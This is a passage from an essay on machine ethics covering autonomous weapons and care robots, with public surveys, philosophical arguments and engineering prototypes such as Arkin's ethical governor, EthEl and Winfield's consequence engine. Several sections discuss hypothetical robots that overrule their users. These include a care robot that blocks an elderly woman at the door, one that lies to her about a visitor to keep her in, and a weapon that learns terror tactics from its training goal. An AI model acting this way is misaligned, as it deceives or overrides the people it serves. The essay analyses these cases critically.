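When a later survey asked about autonomous weapons by name, the order reversed. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain in late 2022. Of those asked about autonomous weapons, 71% were concerned, and concern outweighed the benefits people saw. The opposite was true of robotic care assistants. The wording may not explain the whole change, because the surveys were ten years apart.

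Americans are also wary of such weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that 79% of adults want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It found that 21% would develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them without deploying them. Gallup found 48% against developing autonomous weapons and 39% in favour, but support rose to 53% when it asked people to suppose that other nations had developed them first.

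Attitudes to care robots depend more on how the question is put. TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* describes a survey by the technology company Hexagon in which 82% of British adults wanted humans to look after sick, elderly and young people, and 5% would choose a robot. Hexagon's ethicist, Blay Whitby, says most people answer yes if asked whether technology should help them stay independent at home for longer. Researchers at the European Commission found that most people were fairly positive about social robots in healthcare. But CORDIS's *Ethical innovation could turn scepticism into acceptance in robotics* reports that healthcare and military uses were among the major concerns in a consultation of 742 people in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

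People's reasons are more useful here than the totals. In the British survey, 78% of those asked about care robots worried that patients would miss out on human contact. The most common worries about weapons were relying on them too much (54%) and not knowing who was responsible for a mistake (53%). Fear of losing human contact is a reason not to replace carers, but it doesn't settle what a robot may do when a patient tries to leave. Being shut in was not among the three most common worries about care robots, but people chose from a list that may not have included it.

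Prescott thinks ethicists have made care robots seem more dangerous than they are by imagining a slippery slope that ends with machines looking after old people with hardly any humans involved. Suppose each falling tree in a forest has a 90% chance of knocking down the next. On average only ten trees fall, and the chance of losing the fiftieth is about 0.6%. Similarly, several things would all have to go wrong before old people were left alone with robots, and governments that let it happen would lose votes. This is a fair answer to the fear of isolation, but not to the problem of the blocked door, which requires only one robot and one rule.

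### Soldiers' excuses

Eggert also claims that different principles apply to machines and people, because only people can have excuses. Soldiers who kill the wrong people often had bad information, had no time to think, or acted under threats, which at least partly excuses them. A weapon can't deserve blame, so there is nothing to excuse it from. Eggert infers that what is merely excusable for a soldier must remain impermissible for a weapon, so the principles for weapons must be much more restrictive.

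The conclusion doesn't follow. A soldier needs an excuse only if the principle forbids the killing, so removing the excuse doesn't change how strict the principle is.

Eggert is more convincing about what engineers should copy. Armies sensibly write their rules to allow for soldiers' fear. An engineer who used soldiers' actual conduct as the standard for a weapon would build the effects of fear into a machine that has no fear.

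Self-defence makes a bigger difference. In Arkin's case of the car that fails to stop at a checkpoint, suppose the car is 100 metres away and doing 50 km/h, so it will arrive in about seven seconds. Suppose also that one in five cars that fail to stop carries a bomb (an invented figure). Some people would say that a soldier is justified, and not merely excused, in shooting at those odds to save his own life, even though the driver is probably innocent. An unattended weapon could not have that justification, because it would be killing a probably innocent driver to save a piece of equipment.

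But if six soldiers are asleep behind the weapon, the justification applies again, because the weapon is protecting them as a sentry would. Since the justification depends on whose life is at risk, a human sentry behind bombproof glass, with nobody else in danger, ought to hold his fire just as the unattended weapon should.

The people who wrote the weapon's rules also had months to think, while the soldier had seven seconds, so a lack of time can't excuse them as it may excuse him. Similarly, people might forgive a night nurse who grips a patient's arm too hard at the end of a double shift, but they shouldn't forgive an engineer who, working unhurried at a desk, set a robot's grip that high.

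### May a care robot favour its user?

People may give some priority to themselves and to those close to them. In Eggert's example, nobody has to give up her own life to save five strangers. A state, however, has to count all its citizens' lives equally. This leads to what Eggert calls the problem of partiality. Eggert doesn't settle whether a car may protect its driver at some cost to strangers if she may do so herself, or whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government should decide. But Eggert points out that if the car may not do for its passengers what they may do for themselves, its principles differ from theirs.

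A care robot's choice is easy when one of the needs is small. If the woman it looks after wants a cup of tea and her neighbour has just fallen on the landing, the tea can wait. Suppose instead that both women have fallen and are equally hurt, and the robot can lift only one of them first. The woman's daughter could help her mother first without wronging the neighbour, and she could pay a nurse to do the same. It would be strange if a robot she bought for the purpose had to toss a coin. The robot has no preference of its own, but it can act on one that somebody else is entitled to have.

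In a council care home where one robot serves forty residents, nobody is entitled to come first, and the robot should go to whoever needs it most. One limit applies everywhere. A daughter may help her mother before a stranger, but she may not knock a child down the stairs to reach her mother sooner, and a robot may not do it for her.

Owners might even prefer robots that are less partial than they are themselves. Suppose a block has forty flats, each with its own robot, and each resident falls on the stairs once a year, out of reach of the robot at home. If every robot serves only its owner, anyone who falls lies there until somebody comes past. If the nearest robot always answers, each robot is away for perhaps ten minutes about once a year. Almost anyone would accept that arrangement. No owner can set it up alone, but a manufacturer can, because it writes the same rule for all forty robots.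 Forty families with human carers would have good reason to make the same agreement, so the rule doesn't require a special morality for machines.

Partiality causes a more bitter dispute in war. In 2005, Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued that a state may put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians who are not its citizens and not under its control. Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must take as much care with those civilians as they would with their own. Uncrewed weapons remove much of the reason for the dispute, because there is no soldier present to protect. An army that risked civilians' lives to save a drone would usually be putting equipment ahead of people, unless losing the drone would endanger its troops.

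### Robots that should do the wrong thing

Some philosophers think robots should be free of certain restrictions that apply to people. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves defend this view in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter in Oxford University Press's collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, they argue that robots are not really moral agents, so robot ethics ought to be consequentialist, meaning that a robot should do whatever has the best results overall. But they add that it doesn't follow that humans, who are moral agents, may create such robots.

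Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to get organs for five others, even though more people would survive. If prohibitions like this apply only to moral agents, they don't apply to a robot surgeon. We can then only compare the results, as we do when we think it better for a landslide to hit one person than five. On this view, the robot should kill the one patient to save the five, even though it would be wrong for a human surgeon to do so.

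A consequentialist care robot would be alarming to live with. If a woman in its care refused to stay indoors, the robot would take her refusal into account only because of the effects of overruling her, such as how upset she would be. If she was likely to fall and would soon get over her annoyance, it would keep the door shut. It would also falsely tell her that a visitor was coming if that kept her happily in her chair all afternoon.

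Robots can be such that they should behave like this even though nobody may build robots that do. On this view, a claim about what a robot "should" do ranks outcomes, whereas a claim about what its builders may do judges an action. Similarly, one can say that it would be better for a runaway lorry to hit an empty shed than a bus without giving anyone permission to let lorries roll down hills. Every robot has builders, and they are subject to all the usual prohibitions, so engineers can't use the conclusion as a specification even if Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are right about robots.

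### The footbridge and the two bombers

Eggert reaches a similar worry through the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Eggert assumes that turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not, although one person dies and five live in both versions.

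The usual explanation is that the pusher treats the man as a means. Eggert suggests that this is wrong partly because the pusher takes advantage of another person, and not only because of what happens to the man. If a robot is on the footbridge instead, no moral agent is there to take advantage of him. It might then be permissible for the robot to push him, and people could make a forbidden act permissible by handing it to a machine. Eggert calls this "perverting permissibility".

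People seem to find such acts easier to accept at a distance. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that about twice as many people approved of using a remote switch to drop the man through a trapdoor as of pushing him by hand, though he dies either way.

In Eggert's other example, a tactical bomber attacks an unjust enemy's weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, and a terror bomber kills civilians deliberately to break the enemy's morale. Many people think the tactical bomber may be justified and the terror bomber can't be, even if the same number of civilians die. Now suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills the people living next to it. If someone hacked it to attack the people and it hit the factory by accident, the killing was wrong. If it was aiming at the factory and the deaths were a proportionate side effect, the attack may have been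 justified. Nobody can tell from the wreckage which of these happened, and the machine may not have intentions at all.

Engineers can, however, run the same attack in simulation with the houses empty. A weapon whose target is the factory will still fire. If it does not fire once the people have gone, their deaths were helping it to reach its goal. Suppose a company trains a weapon to make enemy units withdraw, and in training the units withdraw soonest when their families' homes are burning. The weapon might then learn to do what the terror bomber does, although nobody intended or ordered terror and the software had no concept of it.

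### What the victims can claim

Eggert suggests avoiding the problem by looking at the victims' rights instead of the attacker's character. The man on the footbridge has a right not to be killed, whoever or whatever pushes him. A weapon might similarly have a rule never to kill civilians, whether or not it was an agent.

This seems right about the footbridge. The man isn't liable to be harmed and hasn't agreed to anything, and his complaint is no weaker when a robot pushes him. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that people have a particularly strong claim against being made to serve other people's purposes. That would explain why terror bombing and pushing the man are both wrong, and it applies to the robot too. Even if the robot has no purposes of its own, engineers who put it on the bridge to stop trolleys by pushing passers-by in front of them are using the man for their purposes.

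The rule about civilians is less satisfactory. Taken literally, it would ban nearly every attack, since no sensor can rule out the presence of a civilian. It would also forbid the tactical bomber's attack, even though Eggert's own contrast implies that this attack may be justified. Any version weak enough to allow that attack would just restate discrimination and proportionality, the principles that already apply to soldiers.

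The victims' rights also have to limit what the machine does, rather than give it a number of violations to minimise. Robert Nozick drew this distinction in 1974 and called such limits "side constraints". Suppose a weapon is programmed to minimise the number of civilians murdered. It might bomb one family to frighten a militia out of murdering two others. Under a side constraint, it may not bomb the family, whatever the militia goes on to do. The constraint exists for the family's sake, but it restricts this particular weapon's conduct, so it has the same form as the prohibitions that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves would reserve for moral agents. A program can follow a rule of that form without being an agent, because it only needs to rule out the forbidden options before it compares the rest.

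The woman wanted to go out, and her right to do so doesn't depend on whether the robot blocking the door is an agent. Part of what people resent about paternalism is the insult of having another person decide that they aren't fit to run their own lives. A robot without a mind can't insult her, but the insult remains because someone at the manufacturer decided, without ever meeting her, that a person with her risk score should stay in.

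## Is it wrong to leave the decision to a machine that decides well?

The weapon that destroyed the city and the robot that blocked the door both decided badly, so we need another example to ask whether it is wrong to leave decisions to a machine that usually decides well. Arkin hopes that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes like the one at the farm, human crews kill 20 civilians by mistake and such a weapon kills 10. Keeping the human crews would mean ten more civilian deaths. Several philosophers argue that leaving the decision to the weapon could still be wrong.

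### The racist soldier

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued roughly as follows:

1. To kill rightly in war, one must do it for the right reasons, such as protecting people from an unjust attack.
2. Machines can't act for reasons.
3. So a machine can't kill rightly, even if it kills exactly the people whom a good soldier would have killed.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first premise with the example of a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. His country is fighting a just war, and he shoots only lawful targets. His commanders still seem to have a reason to keep him at home, even if another soldier would have shot the same people. A machine feels no hatred, so Purves and colleagues compare it to a sociopath, who doesn't enjoy hurting people but never treats the harm as a reason to stop. They accept that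 large enough benefits could outweigh their objection.

The example is less clear than it looks. A commander would worry that the racist soldier might shoot prisoners as soon as nobody was watching. If we were certain he never would, his character would still be vile, but it would be harder to say that the shootings he did carry out were impermissible. A surgeon who takes out an appendix only for the fee does nothing impermissible. Killing may differ from surgery in this respect, but that needs an argument.

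A bomb doesn't act for reasons, and few people object to bombs on that ground. Purves and colleagues reply, in a passage that Semler quotes, that a bullet that chose its own targets "would be a very different bullet indeed". Semler answers that a hurricane is far more complex than a gust of wind but still isn't an agent. If Semler is right, the weapon is more like the bullet than the sociopath, and the reasons that count are those of the person who launched it. A commander who launches it to stop an invasion has a good reason. But if the weapon searches a whole province for targets for a week, the commander's reason covers only the *kind* of person it may kill, and nobody has considered whether there is a reason to kill the particular man it finds.

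### Camilla's choice

Semler makes a different argument, starting with the example of Camilla, an executive who has to fire one of two employees. There is a correct choice, but she doesn't have time to work it out, and her company lets her delegate it. Flipping a coin would be unreliable. Her assistant manager and an AI system would each pick the person she would have picked herself, and either could give her good reasons. Semler thinks she may delegate the decision to the assistant manager but would do wrong by delegating it to the AI.

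The first premise is that some decisions ought to be moral actions, which only a moral agent can perform. The second is that an AI system merely behaves, as the wind does. So if Camilla leaves the choice to the AI, she turns what ought to be an action into mere behaviour.

This matters to Fabiana, whom the system selects to lose her job, because being wronged comes with what Semler calls a "moral toolkit". Marcel can demand an apology or compensation from a passer-by who pushes him over, but not from the wind. Fabiana can't accuse the system of failing in its duty to her. Semler argues that she isn't better off for having suffered only a harm and not a wrong as well, because if nothing could violate her right to a fair decision, nothing could respect it either. Similarly, people who never made promises would never break one, but they would miss out on something valuable.

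It also matters to Camilla. Semler imagines a world of "Moral Shrinking", in which reliable machines make all the moral decisions and people do little more than set up the machines. People would get worse at hard decisions for lack of practice and would have less to do with one another.

The toolkit mainly helps people who have suffered from a mistake. In the strikes on farms, the weapon makes half as many mistakes, so half as many families need the toolkit. A farmer who could choose would surely prefer a lower risk of being killed to his widow having stronger grounds for complaint.

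Fabiana also probably still has a complaint about being fired. Semler considers the reply that Camilla has wronged her, but objects that Fabiana could then complain only about the use of an algorithm, not about the firing itself. But Camilla presumably still signs the dismissal letter. Semler allows that delegating a decision may just mean committing oneself to act on the result, in which case Camilla herself fires Fabiana. With an autonomous weapon, no one takes a comparable step between the launch and the explosion, so Semler's argument applies better to weapons than to firing employees. Semler thinks it reasonable to prohibit such weapons because so much is at stake for the victim, but sees nothing wrong with letting an AI calendar decide whose meeting comes first.

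### Sophie's choice

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi doctor forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Anyone who made that choice calmly would have failed to understand it. Eggert thinks some decisions ought to be difficult, and that finding them difficult is part of moral receptiveness, which includes caring about getting them right.

This suggests a third argument, which Eggert makes tentatively. When a decision may deprive innocent people of their rights, we owe them a morally receptive decision-maker. Machines aren't morally receptive, so we have a reason not to let them make such decisions, however accurate they are. This lack of receptiveness might be enough to rule out machines for criminal sentencing, but it is no objection to a machine that sorts recycling. Eggert leaves open which other decisions require a morally receptive decision-maker,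 but thinks they probably include those in which it is permissible to harm innocent people to prevent something worse.

If the decision is right, it isn't obvious what caring adds. Caring may matter most after the attack. A commander who orders a proportionate attack, knowing that it may kill a family, ought to find out whether it did, tell the relatives, and look harder for an alternative next time. An army that uses autonomous weapons could do the same, but it may be less inclined to if none of its members feels that the deaths were their doing.

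John Danaher, by contrast, suggests in Semler's account that people might do well to leave tragic choices to machines, because every option leaves a moral stain on whoever chooses. Leaving the choice to a machine might have been a mercy to Sophie, who was forced to choose which of her children would live. It would be more dangerous to relieve generals of such choices, because dreading them is one of the things that make generals look for another way.

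Caring can also lead soldiers to spare people they may lawfully kill, as Orwell did. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a targeting system could correctly identify enemy combatants and still miss reasons not to attack them, because nobody can train it on every such reason. They believe this kind of judgment can't be coded, since otherwise somebody would probably have done it. That is weak evidence, because machines have learned from examples to do many things that nobody could write down as rules. And a weapon that missed good reasons for mercy would not decide as well as we are assuming.

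Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes a more modest claim about mercy. A soldier with orders to kill can still refuse at the last moment, out of pity. Once somebody has launched a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can make that choice. Enemy soldiers have no right to this mercy, so Leveringhaus thinks a large enough fall in casualties could make up for losing it.

### Death by algorithm

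Christof Heyns (2017), a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asks two questions about autonomous weapons. The first, "can they do it?", is whether a machine can attack people lawfully. The second, "should they do it?", is whether robots should have the power of life and death over people at all. Giving them that power may violate the right to dignity as well as the right to life. The ICRC (2022), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, similarly objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". Much of the public seems to agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that they would "cross a moral line".

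The objection is that human dignity requires whoever decides to kill someone to recognise them as a human being whose life has value, and a machine can detect only that its sensor readings match a target profile. On this view, a machine therefore violates a person's dignity when it decides to kill them, even if they are an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

Leveringhaus replies with the example of Tam, who programs a weapon to kill enemy combatants. Tam decides that combatants will die, and the weapon only selects which ones. An artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions doesn't choose among the soldiers there either, and may never know why one died and another lived. During the Kosovo war, NATO's bomber pilots dropped their bombs from 15,000 feet without seeing the people below. Leveringhaus concludes that either all such killing threatens human dignity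 or none of it does.

Defenders of the objection could accept that high-altitude bombing is an affront to dignity but say that autonomous weapons are a worse one. The pilot at least knows where and when the bomb will fall, and can decide not to release it. But a human killer may show far less respect than a machine. The racist soldier sees his victims' faces and is glad to shoot them. A man who could choose between being killed by the racist and by Tam's weapon would have little reason to think that the racist honoured his dignity. At most, one can say that the racist *ought* to have recognised the man's worth, which it makes no sense to demand of a missile.

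It is also hard to believe that dignity should count for more than any number of lives. In the 1,000 strikes, ten more civilians die if humans make the decisions. Those ten people have dignity too, and the crews who killed them by mistake did not recognise them as civilians. If the only choice is between the crews and the weapon, saving ten lives seems a good enough reason to use the weapon.

Armies rarely face exactly that choice, because a crew could use the same software and approve each strike. If the software halved the crew's mistakes too, the army could save the ten civilians and keep a person who can refuse a strike, care about it and answer for it. In that case, the four arguments are strong enough to justify keeping the crew, even if doing so is slower or more expensive. It is much less clear that they would justify even two or three more civilian deaths.

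### The case for banning weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't predict or explain, and those that target people. The case for the second ban is mainly legal. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits a general profile, but whether someone is a lawful target may depend on their intentions and can change within seconds. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for his own gain is still protected from attack, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he loses that protection while he is doing it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states understand it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A swarm of weapons that couldn't recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids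 fighting on the basis that no one will be spared.

If a weapon could tell such cases apart as reliably as we have been assuming, this argument would lose much of its force. The dignity objection would not, but it doesn't fit the proposed ban well, because the ban would still let an autonomous weapon attack a tank and kill its crew without anyone having considered their lives. The ICRC's legal argument explains much better why tanks are different. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so it will probably still be one when the weapon strikes, whereas a soldier beside it may have surrendered by then.

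A ban on targeting people wouldn't have covered the weapon in the destroyed city, because the commander set it to attack objects. The ICRC's other proposals would have ruled out that attack. They would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The disarmament group Article 36 had already supported a ban on targeting people in *Targeting people* (2019), while stressing that it would not be enough.

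People who see nothing new in autonomous weapons sometimes point out that landmines have no reasons or feelings either. The comparison gives them little support, because the ICRC counts mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and most states agreed in 1997 to ban the kind that targets people. But it doesn't prove the philosophers right either, because states banned those mines for killing indiscriminately, and mines that target vehicles are still legal.

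The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, and the ban has held. Anti-personnel mines were already in wide use, and some military powers still won't give them up before their rivals do. This difference is a reason to act before anyone knows how accurate autonomous weapons will become. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Less than two weeks earlier, the ICRC (2026) had expressed regret that a conference in Geneva did not agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

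Such a ban might one day prevent the use of a weapon that would have saved lives. It could still be justified, because every army would say that its own weapon was accurate, and other states could hardly check. The ban may prevent many impermissible strikes at the expense of a few permissible ones. But this defence depends on how armies behave, and doesn't show that every strike the ban forbids would be wrong.

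### A robot in the bathroom

Hardly anyone minds that the hoist that lifts them out of bed doesn't care about getting it right. The person in the bed has decided to get up, and the hoist carries out her decision. The arguments about right reasons, mere behaviour and moral receptiveness therefore count against a weapon that picks out people to kill, but not against a care robot that does what its user asks, because she supplies the reasons and makes the decision herself. Semler would also let people give up their claim to a human decision-maker, as long as the choice is theirs and not the delegator's. Fabiana, for example, might prefer the AI to an assistant manager who dislikes her. The old woman can tell a robot to help her wash and tell it to stop tomorrow, but nobody asks an enemy soldier whether he objects to being killed by a machine.

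Robert Sparrow's objection applies even to robots that do exactly what their users want. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a windowless nursing home staffed only by robots. The beds turn the residents over, a machine bathes them, and robot companions chat to them all day. The residents are happy, but no one else has entered the building for five years. Sparrow calls this a dystopia, even if the residents are happier than they would be with overworked human staff.

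The argument starts from the claim that a good life takes more than happiness. Keeping people strapped to their beds on morphine would be bad care, however blissful they were. Sparrow says people also need recognition and respect, among other things. They are recognised when others acknowledge them as particular people and valued members of the community, and respected when others give their aims the same weight as anybody else's. A machine has no inner life and can't share in human feelings, so it can provide neither. People cared for only by robots are therefore worse off, whether or not they notice. Semler makes a similar point with the example of Ernie, who is happy with Bert and doesn't know that Bert is only pretending to love him.

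One reply is that some people would rather have a machine bathe and dress them, because they are embarrassed to have another person do it. Sparrow sees some force in this but gives three answers. A robot can't give people recognition, even if they chose it. People can choose only from what is on offer, and if a country buys robots instead of paying carers properly, the alternative may be to go unwashed. And designers, who often have far more power than isolated old people, build their own ideas of what matters into the machine.

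The first answer, the dignity objection, is the least convincing. It condemns an autonomous weapon because no person is there when it decides to kill. But a woman who is embarrassed when a hurried stranger washes her gets little recognition from the stranger, and she may want a robot precisely because nobody would be there to see her. If a person's absence can be a relief, it can't be an indignity in itself. Whether it is one depends on what the machine is doing to someone and whether they want a person there.

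Sparrow's point about the available choices is much stronger. Suppose a carer visits the woman for 40 minutes a day and spends 25 of them washing and dressing her. A robot then takes over that part. If the carer still stays for 40 minutes, they have more time to talk. If the care agency cuts the visit to 15 minutes, she loses whatever conversation they had during the wash. Sparrow expects agencies to cut the visits because they are under constant pressure to save money. That would be a better reason to guarantee her the 40 minutes than to refuse her the robot.

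Sparrow's argument hardly applies to weapons, because nobody relies on an enemy for company or a sense of belonging. It is an objection to letting robots replace the people in someone's life, and a single robot that helps with washing doesn't have to do that.

The other arguments apply to care again when a robot overrules its user. A robot might judge decision-making capacity more accurately than most doctors do, and conclude that the woman can't decide for herself whether to go out at night. She hasn't asked for this judgment, and it could take away much of her freedom, so it is more like a criminal sentence than help with a bath. A doctor or carer should make the decision, using the robot's assessment as evidence, and should be willing to hear her side and reconsider. The robot may keep the door shut for the few minutes it takes to reach somebody, since that person can overrule it before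 she has lost much freedom, whereas nobody can undo a killing by an autonomous weapon.

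## Can a machine be built to refuse impermissible acts?

For a machine to refuse an act, an engineer has to turn a moral limit into a test the machine can run before it acts. Arkin used a list of prohibitions, the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson used scores for duties, and the roboticist Alan Winfield used a simulation of what would happen next. For a long time hardly anyone tried this on real robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given them even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own.

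### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated drone. The drone's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor either passes the command on to the weapons or blocks it.

The governor has a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. One prohibition forbids an attack when the drone has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark. One obligation is to engage enemy convoys. The prohibitions that come from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and nobody can change them without "two-key" permission. The orders for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

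The drone may fire only if it passes every part of this test:

permitted = target identified AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies AND the attack is proportionate

A prohibition therefore always overrides an obligation. The drone also holds its fire if an attack would be lawful but nobody has ordered attacks of that kind.

To check proportionality, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from each of the others. It then compares the lowest estimate with a limit set by the target's military importance. Arkin's team made up the limits for the demonstration. They allow no collateral damage for a target rated 1 out of 5, low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. If even the best release point would exceed the limit,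 the governor tries a less effective weapon. If every weapon would exceed it, the drone doesn't attack.

In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

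The order of the search matters a great deal to the taxi's passengers. The bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and a Hellfire missile only 20%, but the missile endangered civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000. The governor stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never checked the missiles once the bomb had passed. The drone was carrying four missiles, and if their chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59% chance of destroying the convoy. Someone has to judge whether protecting the taxi's passengers is worth that loss of effectiveness, and the programmers had already done so by putting the most effective weapon first.

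The governor also treats all sensor data as correct. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research. In the destroyed city, the software labelled homes as military, so those homes would have passed the first part of the test. The governor would have protected any hospitals and churches marked on its map. But it checks each attack separately, so it could have approved thousands of strikes on the streets around them. The ICRC's proposed limit on the number of attacks would have protected the people who lived there better.

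Requiring high certainty before each attack helps less than one might expect. In a town with few combatants, a classifier that reports 95% certainty may be wrong far more often than one time in twenty, and the governor receives only the 95% figure.

Arkin told Robohub that the same framework could work for service robots, and that the team had already developed an "intervening" governor for health care, to help manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver. One could use the same form to prohibit the robot from blocking the door if the woman understands the risk, has told it to move, and isn't endangering anyone else. The robot can detect the word "move" with a microphone, but establishing whether she understands the risk is as hard for it as establishing whether a man with a rifle is a combatant.

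### EthEl and the missed tablet

The Andersons' EthEl reminds a patient to take medicine, and if the patient refuses, it either accepts the refusal or reports it, so it never has to restrain anyone. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* lists the three duties EthEl has to balance: giving the patient the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm that might come from missing it, and respecting the patient's autonomy.

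The Andersons used a learning program to work out how much each duty should count. For each case, they scored how far each possible action violated or satisfied each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave the program the cases on which they thought ethicists agreed, and it searched for a principle that fitted all of them. The principle it found was roughly that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would let the patient come to harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

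EthEl applies this over time. A doctor enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop, and then the same for the benefit. The harm grows steadily:

harm after *t* hours = greatest harm × *t* ÷ hours until the greatest harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from missing a heart tablet could rise steadily to 2 over four hours. The woman refuses the tablet at eight o'clock, so the harm is 0.5 at nine and 1 at ten. If a harm of 1 is enough to outweigh her refusal, the robot reports it at ten. Missing a vitamin pill might do no harm and lose her a benefit of only 1. That loss never becomes serious enough to report, so the robot leaves her alone however often she refuses.

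The doctor's figures cover the medicine but not the patient's reasons for missing it. The woman may have forgotten the tablet or decided, with a clear head, that she would rather put up with the symptoms than feel sick all morning. The clock runs at the same speed in both cases. Like Louis with his falls, she could agree in advance whom the robot may tell and about which medicines, but the robot would then be relying on her agreement rather than on a score.

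A later robot had more actions to choose from. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the robot's scores for each action at a moment when a reminder is due. The table omits three of the robot's seven duties because they score zero for every action. The last column is the sum of the scores.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy | Sum |
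|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the person | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify someone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the scores were simply added up, recharging, reminding and looking for a task would tie, but the robot's principle selects reminding. Compared with recharging, reminding gains two points for honouring commitments and loses two for staying ready, so the principle must give the commitment more weight here. That weighting was learned from the cases, so the robot's ethics can be no better than the judgments of the people who scored those cases.

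The Andersons checked such principles against the opinions of five ethicists, one of whom had worked on the project. The ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 questions, or 88%. But 84 of the questions, or 60%, came from cases the software had learned from. If the ethicists agreed with it on all of those, they agreed on only 39 of the 56 new ones, or 70%.

The robot in the table could not have trapped the woman in her hall, whatever its scores were, because blocking a door isn't on its list of actions.

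### Winfield's consequence engine

The robot in Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), *Towards an Ethical Robot*, has to get in people's way. It and a human are both heading towards a hole. Twice a second, a "consequence engine" simulates about 30 moves the robot could make, looking ten seconds ahead, and scores the danger to the robot and the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

In a simplified version, the robot has four options. If it stands still or goes left, it is safe, but the human falls into the hole (danger scores of 0 for the robot and 10 for the human). If it goes straight ahead, they both fall in (10 and 10). If it goes right, it bumps into the human before she reaches the hole (4 and 4). When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the option that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the option that is least dangerous for her, which here is going right.

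The team tested this with small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. The hole was a square defined only in software, and the "human" was a second robot that couldn't detect it. The ethical robot steered round the hole in every trial it ran alone, and headed off the second robot in every trial where that robot drove towards the hole.

The team then added another "human", so that two were heading for the hole at once. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, over 33 runs, the robot saved one "human" in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14. It had enough time to save one, but Winfield writes that it "dithers". It would set off towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn round, and reach neither in time.

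Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on one. But almost any rule would have worked for two people in equal danger. A robot that tossed a coin and stuck to the result would probably have saved at least one of them in nearly every run. The robot's mistake was to keep switching between them, like a lifeguard who swims back and forth between two drowning children, and it didn't need a moral theory to avoid that.

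The experiment was also easier than real life. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, a laptop ran the simulations, and the team had given the software the hole's location. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield accepts that the robot is ethical only in a limited sense. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had pointed out that it selects actions by one kind of moral consideration, their consequences, which isn't the same as choosing the right action all things considered.

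That limitation causes the problem at the blocked door. Winfield and colleagues compare their rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot that followed this law would stop the woman from going out whenever its simulation showed her falling. It might even bump into her to do so, since a collision scores 4 and a bad fall could score more. Its scores don't account for her knowing about the ice and wanting to go out anyway. So the robot at the door may already be an "ethical robot" in Winfield's sense, working as its engineers intended.

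### The one-line change

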